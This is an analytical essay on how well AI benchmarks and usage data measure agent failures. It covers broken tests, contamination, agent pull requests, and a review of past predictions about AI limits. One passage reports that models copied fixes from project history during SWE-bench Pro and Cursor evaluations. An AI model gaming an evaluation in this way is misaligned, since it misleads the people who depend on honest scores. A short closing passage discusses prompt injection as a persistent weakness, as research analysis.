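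OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI sells models that lose points to faulty tests, so it has an interest in finding them, but it also reported tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

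The best models had scored 80.3% on these tasks, but according to the two reviews, only 73% and 66% of the tasks were sound. If the reviews are right, at least 8 to 14 points of that score came from broken tasks.

Broken tasks can also produce a difference in scores that a theory seems to explain. Suppose a model solves 90% of sound tasks, whatever their length, and fails every broken one. If 5% of short tasks and 30% of long ones are broken, the model will score 85.5% on short tasks and 63% on long ones. A forecaster who had predicted failure on long tasks would seem to be right, but the broken tasks account for the entire 22.5-point gap.

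### Answers that the model has already seen

Contamination has the opposite effect. If a benchmark's problems or solutions were in the training data, the model may remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

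To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another problem and its fix. GPT-5 had the answers while asking, so a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away. The examples prove contamination exists but don't show how much it raises a score.

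An agent can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model lost only about a sixth of its successes, so it could apparently solve most of the retrieved tasks without looking up the fix, whether by reasoning or from memory. Counting copied answers would therefore have exaggerated how much retrieval raised the score, and measuring that effect required an experiment.

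### Professional work chosen by researchers

Benchmarks made from finished professional projects come closer to real use, but researchers still choose the tasks. The largest is Berkeley's *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers 55 fields of work done on computers. More than 250 specialists helped build it, contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. Programs check most of the results against a reference. Of the 1,490 tasks, 150 are public and the rest are private. The researchers plan to rotate tasks between the two groups to limit contamination.

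The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The difficulty groups partly reflect what agents could already do, which makes the zero less surprising. With partial credit, the average score on the easiest group was 64.7%, so the agent often did much of the work without finishing it correctly.

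The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the 105 Berkeley tasks that need no Windows software. Its high average on one benchmark therefore poorly predicted its performance on longer tasks on the same kind of machine.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a wrong approach, which they attribute to missing specialist knowledge. Agents tended to write improvised scripts instead of using the profession's own software, even though 34% of the public tasks are meant mainly for graphical programs. This suggests that an agent will do worse when a task depends on specialist software than when a code library can do the same job. Testing this prediction would require matched pairs of tasks, because tasks that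 need specialist software may also be harder in other ways.

PYMNTS's July 2026 report *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Sun as saying the team built the exam to check forecasts that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The results count against those forecasts for the systems tested, which don't include GPT-6 Astra.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, reports even lower scores on paid freelance work. It used 240 projects in 23 categories, taken from platforms such as Upwork (Hills, *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*). A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best of six systems, Manus, succeeded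 in 2.5% of the projects, or about six, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 0.8%, or about two. All six systems are now out of date. The results also couldn't show which features of a project cause failure, because testing a theory about that requires tasks on which the system succeeds more often.

A model's measured success rate depends as much on the grading standard as on the choice of tasks. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, meaning usable without edits, in about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 never exceeded 50%. These figures show that a stricter standard lowers the success rate, but they don't establish Fortune's conclusion that AI will probably fail at jobs that require several steps, creativity or precision.

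### Rejected pull requests

Coding agents leave a public record when they work on open-source projects. An agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 71% overall, including 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make software faster. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks.

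The merge rate for performance work is low for four of the five agents, and the fifth made only three such requests. The low rate for bug fixes is less consistent across agents. Maintainers merged 82% of the fixes by OpenAI's Codex and 81% of its new features, so part of the overall difference between fixes and features comes from which agents did which work.

A bigger problem for anyone testing a theory is that many pull requests go unmerged for reasons other than faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 unmerged requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human attention and 23% duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, and clearly incorrect solutions for 3%. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejections, excluding requests that only bots had reviewed. The agent had clearly failed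 in 35.7%, the project's workflow was the cause in 31.2%, and the rest had no visible reason. Agent failures could therefore account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of these rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were the agent's fault.

Some of the other causes are unrelated to code quality. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists seven reasons that appeared only for agents' pull requests, including lack of access to private data and lack of trust in AI-written code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to the provider, as when GitHub's Copilot reached its request limit.

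Maintainers reject some pull requests from people too, so an agent's rejection rate needs to be compared with the human rate. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers merged 475 of 567 pull requests by agents (84%) and 516 of 567 by people (91%). That seven-point gap is a better measure of the agents' performance than their 16% rejection rate, although the two groups may not have attempted equally hard work.

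### Usage logs and incident reports

AI companies can see far more of what people do with their models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's January 2026 report on Claude usage draws on a million chats and a million API transcripts from November 2025. Claude itself read the anonymised transcripts and estimated whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. *Anthropic Economic Index*, an unofficial website based on the released data, gives a success rate of 66.9%, apparently for the chats.

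Anthropic reports that AI's success rate falls as the time a person would need for a task rises, and presents this as a complement to METR's time horizons. Counting failures also led the company to cut its estimate of the productivity gains from AI roughly in half.

The agreement with METR supports the general idea that longer tasks are harder, but the two curves measure different things. METR gives every agent the same tasks, while Claude's users decide what to ask, can correct the model along the way, and can break a long job into short requests. The judge is also a version of the model it is judging, so it may overlook the same mistakes.

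Incident databases collect reports of harm, often from the press. Gupta reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in 2025, partly because of wider use and better reporting. Nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident. If use had doubled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. A database can therefore show that a predicted kind of failure happens, but not that one kind of task fails more often than another.

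### What a company would have to record

Users tend to give a system the tasks they expect it to handle, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 40% of all long ones, but users submit only the long tasks that look manageable, and it succeeds on 80% of those. The logs then show a gap of 10 points instead of 50. Users also get better at choosing tasks, or at writing requests. PPC Land reports that in a sample Anthropic (2026) took in February, people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after Anthropic allowed for task type, model and country.

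To remove this bias, a company would have to list the tasks that staff kept for themselves as well as those they gave to the AI. It could then give the AI a random sample of the tasks staff kept, while a person still did them as usual. Comparing the two results would show how well the AI does on tasks that people don't trust it with, at little risk to the work.

Failures also go unnoticed. A chat may end with a thank-you and count as a success even if the code breaks the next day. Someone who doesn't know the prediction should therefore check a random sample of apparent successes after a fixed time, such as a month, as well as the cases that led to complaints.

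A third problem is that the number of attempts is usually unknown. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If the user starts a new chat for each attempt and the third succeeds, the log contains two failures and a success, or only the success if the user made the earlier attempts with another company's model. Every attempt at the same job, including those the user abandoned, should have the same task number.

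People also repair what the AI produces. Among 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found 28 in which reviewers had changed the code themselves and another 28 in which the agent had revised it after feedback. If the company recorded only that a pull request was merged, it would miss these changes. It would need to keep the first output, the final version, and the time people spent on the changes between them.

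For each task, the record should also contain the model version, the harness, and the forecast, written before the attempt. It should give the reason for any rejection, so that duplicates and provider faults don't count as failures of the model. Anthropic (2026) has moved some way towards this. It began surveying users in April, and since June it has labelled the output of each conversation and reported different products separately. But transcripts and surveys don't show whether a particular piece of work proved sound.

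### From benchmark to deployment

No published study seems to have registered a constructive prediction and tested it first on a benchmark and then in deployment. In the closest study, METR (2026) asked whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough for the projects it was written for.

METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 points below the automatic test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

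Their objections ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to solve the problem. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than the Anthropic models' patches, a difference the automatic tests could not detect. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked on old issues in private copies of the projects, without their usual automatic checks. The study measures how far a benchmark score overstates acceptance under those conditions, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted which patches the maintainers would reject.

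## How earlier predictions of failure turned out

Several researchers and writers have made dated, public predictions about what AI systems would not be able to do, and enough time has passed to check many of them. These predictions are a biased sample because people remember bold claims, especially those that a new model soon refutes. Counting how many were right therefore wouldn't show how reliable such forecasts are in general. It is more useful to compare the reasons behind the predictions with what happened.

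### Examples that no model would get right

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without seeing what they describe. It manages small talk but has no useful advice for an islander chased by a bear and armed only with sticks. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear prompt and the words "Three plus five equals", and it completed both badly. They argued that no pure language model could do the arithmetic.

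That prediction was easy to test and proved wrong the same year, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only on next-token prediction, added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after a few examples. The bear prompt is a worse test, because the right advice depends on the kind of bear and Bender and Koller gave no scoring rule. Their general claim about meaning hasn't been refuted, but only because it doesn't specify which tasks a system without meaning must fail.

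Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a similar example in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", and concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 answered such questions easily a year after the interview. By then the example was on the internet, so a correct answer to that exact question proves little. But LeCun's reasoning applied to other everyday physical facts too, and models clearly learned many of those from text. The car-wash question shows that they still overlook some.

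In June 2022, when image generators often attached features to the wrong objects, the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that larger models would solve the problem. They chose five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the images, and declared the bet won in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the conditions. The early dispute shows that even a bet with fixed prompts needs an agreed judge. GPT-4o also differed from the 2022 systems in more than size, so the result doesn't confirm Alexander's view that size alone would be enough.

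### Marcus's limits and wagers

Gary Marcus has published many examples of AI failures. He argues that they occur because neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and lack explicit models of the world. In 2020, he showed that GPT-2 failed to give the correct number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Later models handled many of his examples. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, describes a recurring pattern in which people, often Marcus, claim that language models can never do something and the next version promptly does it.

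Marcus's wagers are harder to dismiss because they cover broad abilities and have end dates. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not master a set of five tasks by 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Musk did not accept. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Neither deadline has passed. A panel will have to interpret words such as "reliably", and because the tasks are so varied, the number completed will be weak evidence for or against Marcus's explanation.

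Marcus also correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still hallucinate and make foolish mistakes. But he didn't say how often, so almost any imperfect system would have confirmed his prediction.

### Planning with disguised names

Planning research provided a better test, because its central prediction could be checked on pairs of problems that differed only in wording. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by a group at Arizona State University that included Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati, tested models on these problems and on disguised versions. One disguise changed the action "pickup" to "attack" and "unstack" to "feast", and another replaced the names with random strings. The rules stayed the same, so every solution to the original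 still works once its words are replaced. Such disguises don't affect conventional planning programs, and Drew McDermott had used one in a 1998 competition to check that those programs didn't depend on a particular subject.

GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in plain wording, one when the problems used misleading words, and none when they used random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark, treats this kind of drop as a sign of pattern matching instead of reasoning.

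In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalized the claim, writing that such models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They argued that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is, whereas planning can require a long search, so a correct plan must come from approximate retrieval of similar plans. Retrieval depends on familiar words, so changing the words should cause failure. In a footnote, they added that a chain of thought essentially changes the nature of the original prompt or training, though they also reported that prompting for one hardly improved planning.

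One objection was that the disguise made the problems hard to read as well as unfamiliar. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that "feast" is an odd thing for one object to do to another, and that people would struggle with random strings too. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, partly answer this. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems when they gave it the translation back into ordinary block terms.

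The same study tested o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 52.8% of problems disguised with misleading words, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. It solved only 23.63% of larger, undisguised problems that needed at least 20 moves. It recognised 27% of unsolvable problems as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54%.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later tested models without tools on 360 new, much harder tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The table shows the share of problems solved with plain names and with random strings. The first two rows use small Blocksworld problems, so they can't be compared directly with the other rows.

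| Model | Problems | Plain | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600 small | 97.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 hard | 5.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 hard | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 | 360 hard | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 hard | 68.1% | 64.2% |

The best conventional planner solved 65.0% of the hard tasks within 30 minutes each, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of it on plain tasks and nearly level on disguised ones. The impossibility prediction has therefore failed for reasoning models. As predicted, disguising the tasks lowered success for every model in the table, but the loss has shrunk from all of the tasks GPT-4 could solve undisguised to about 6% of those Gemini 3.1 Pro could.

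In its reasoning text, Gemini often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped. Yet it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never identified.

Disguising a planning problem still lowers performance. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested a model on Blocksworld problems with more and more of the symbols renamed. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions.

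### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most predictions of failure concern a task that a model can't do yet. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for the best entry and asked for at least 300 examples of each task and an explanation of why the task mattered. They ran the entries on unpublished models from Anthropic and DeepMind as well, so that contestants could not simply exploit quirks of the public ones.

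*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of 99 submissions won prizes, all of them third prizes of $5,000. No entry met the standard for a higher prize, mainly because none showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in practice. People agreed with the intended answers in at least 98% of the examples they checked, so the questions were fair and the answer keys reliable.

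McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. The table gives one winning task for each and the first later result that bears on it.

| Proposed cause | Example | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model |
| The model imitates common human errors | Judge an argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" | GPT-4 was nearly perfect |
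| The model does an easier, similar task | Answer "A beagle is not a type of…" with a pigeon, not a dog | Google's largest PaLM model improved but stayed near chance |
| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | Judge a bet by its odds after examples in which every good bet won | GPT-4 scored 100% |

The third cause implies that the decline should end as models grow. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easier one, which gives the wrong answer. A large enough model can do the real task, so accuracy recovers, and the graph of accuracy against model size is U-shaped.

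Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found this pattern when they tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy turned upward on six of the 11 tasks and rose steadily on a seventh. Larger models still did worse on the other four, but adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline. On several of the tasks where accuracy turned upward, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues offered the easier-task explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

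The contest therefore identified real failures, but the trend did not reliably predict how larger models would perform. By 2025 most of the tasks had become easy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues ran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). All three models scored above 98% on the logical argument task, and most were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. The exception was again the task with famous phrases, on which Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly.

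Gema and colleagues then looked for new tasks on which longer reasoning, rather than a larger model, lowers accuracy. In one, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. They also drew five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest.

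*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies this second method, sorting answers by length, to other benchmarks and finds that, with distractions present, answers with longer reasoning are less accurate for every model tested. The sorting can't show that the length causes the errors, because a model may write more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. The experiment that set Claude's reasoning budget is better evidence, but o3 stayed accurate when its budget was set the same way. Irrelevant material therefore predicts failure more reliably than long reasoning does.

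### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a large store of practised skills doesn't count. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* summarises his argument that language models seem to reason because they have seen so many problems that they can match new ones to old ones. The prediction built into ARC's design is that, if each hidden task has a new rule, this matching should not help, and making the model larger should help very little.

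For five years the scores fitted this prediction. According to ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize responded with harder tests, but scores on those tests rose faster.

| Test | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 75.7% in December 2024 (o3 preview); 98% in 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
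| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | a few percent | over 50% in December 2025 (GPT-5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.16% in July (Claude Opus 5); 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra) |

The early ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the latest comes from its report on Astra with the standard harness. AI systems first scored above 50% about five years after the release of the first test, about nine months after the second, and at most six months after the third. A near-zero score on a new test has become weak evidence of a lasting limit, partly because the designers look for tasks that current systems fail.

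In mid-2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* put a 75% chance on language models continuing to improve at ARC and block problems as the models grew. It gave only a 10% chance that a model would reach 85% on ARC by itself before a system combining a model with other software did. The o3 preview passed 85% within months, but it used more computation than the contest allowed and had trained on part of ARC's public data, so even this fairly precise forecast is hard to score. After o1-preview's results on disguised block problems, the author added a note that they should significantly raise confidence that language models can reason in general.

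### Ruthenis's forecasts

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, predicts limits for language models in general. It argues that they are good only at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at problems very similar to those. It predicts that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" and that models will reliably fail outside the environments they were trained in.

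Ruthenis made a testable prediction that GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the planning tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study, and GPT-5 solved 205. This suggests he was wrong, though the study didn't test GPT-4.5. Ruthenis could answer that he meant gains from larger pre-training, and that GPT-5's gains came from reasoning training, which Corrêa and colleagues also think is likely. His prediction was probably wrong about GPT-5 as released, but it is still unclear whether he was right about pre-training.

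His forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, erred in the other direction. He mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, but the best models still failed most of its problems then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Ruthenis had written that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold if mathematics were "solved", but he didn't say what would count as solving it.

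He also expected rival views to lose plausibility by the end of 2025. That did not happen, because METR's time horizons kept growing quickly. He had objected, though, that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. His central forecast, that language models will be widely used in the 2030s but only as tools, can't be scored yet.

### Whether the limits were real

The planning and ARC results can be interpreted in two ways. Either the limit never existed, and better training and prompting revealed what language models could do all along, or the limit was real, and developers overcame it by changing the systems in the way the theory required.

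For planning, a comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that the predicted limit was real. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, came out in 2025, two years after GPT-4. It still solved none of the disguised tasks, whereas GPT-5 solved 152. Kambhampati and colleagues had attributed planning failures to the fixed time a model spends on each token. A long chain of thought gives a model more time on harder problems, so Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models".

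Their theory was less successful at predicting what would work. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended pairing a language model with external programs that check its plans, and thought it unlikely that models would become capable of such reasoning on their own. The models Corrêa and colleagues tested had no external checker while they worked. Someone who read in 2024 that "LLMs can't plan" would have been misled about the products on sale a year later, whatever researchers called them.

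Chollet's case is similar. He had long argued that progress on ARC would require a search through possible programs, guided by a neural network. When o3 succeeded, he suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought in much this way, and that more computation would not have let GPT-4 match it. But he acknowledged that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 works. His explanation is plausible, but a theory deserves more credit if its proponents name the necessary change beforehand than if they recognise it afterwards in whatever system succeeds.

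In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got good results on ARC by having GPT-4o write many candidate programs and running them to see which fitted the examples. This fits both the interpretation that GPT-4o already had the ability and the interpretation that it needed the search Chollet had called for. Either way, the practical prediction is that GPT-4o fails when it has to answer directly and does much better inside a harness that searches.

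### Verdicts and what lasted

| Prediction | Reason offered | How testable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | text alone carries no meaning | exact task, any model | wrong within the year |
| LeCun, 2022: no text-trained model will learn that an object moves with its table | the fact is in no text | exact example, no end date | wrong |
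| Vitor, 2022: larger image models will not combine objects correctly | the flaw is more than a lack of size | fixed prompts and date | lost in 2025 |
| Marcus, 2022 and 2024: AI will not master most of a list of broad tasks | poor generalisation, no world model | dated, but needs judges | open until 2027 and 2029 |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: language models cannot plan by themselves | fixed time per token | program checks plans; "by themselves" is disputable | wrong for reasoning models |
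| Arizona State group, 2023: disguising names lowers success | retrieval depends on words | matched pairs | held, with a much smaller gap |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2023: larger models do worse on 11 tasks | four causes | fixed data, several model families | reversed on most tasks |
| Chollet, 2019: language models will stay weak at new ARC tasks | they match old problems | hidden tasks | held for five years, then failed |
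| Ruthenis, 2025: training in reasoning will not spread beyond checkable tasks | models know only points near their training data | no agreed measure | open |

Predictions that a kind of system would never do something have been the least accurate, especially when they were based on one or two published examples. The predictions that have held up are that systems will do worse on one kind of task than another, which can remain true even as they improve at both. Models still plan less successfully when the names in a problem are disguised, irrelevant material still misleads some reasoning models, and o1 still decoded improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones. In each case, researchers can produce new examples, and developers have reduced the proposed cause but not removed it.

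Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it is supposed to process, may belong on the same list. McKenzie and colleagues expected it to persist because models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved supports that prediction, but not the stronger claim that larger models are more vulnerable.

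A prediction that a model will do worse on one version of a task than another can stay true after the difference has become too small to matter much in practice, as the 6% loss on disguised tasks shows. The difference can also go the other way. On the Blocksworld tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 with plain names and 39 with random strings.
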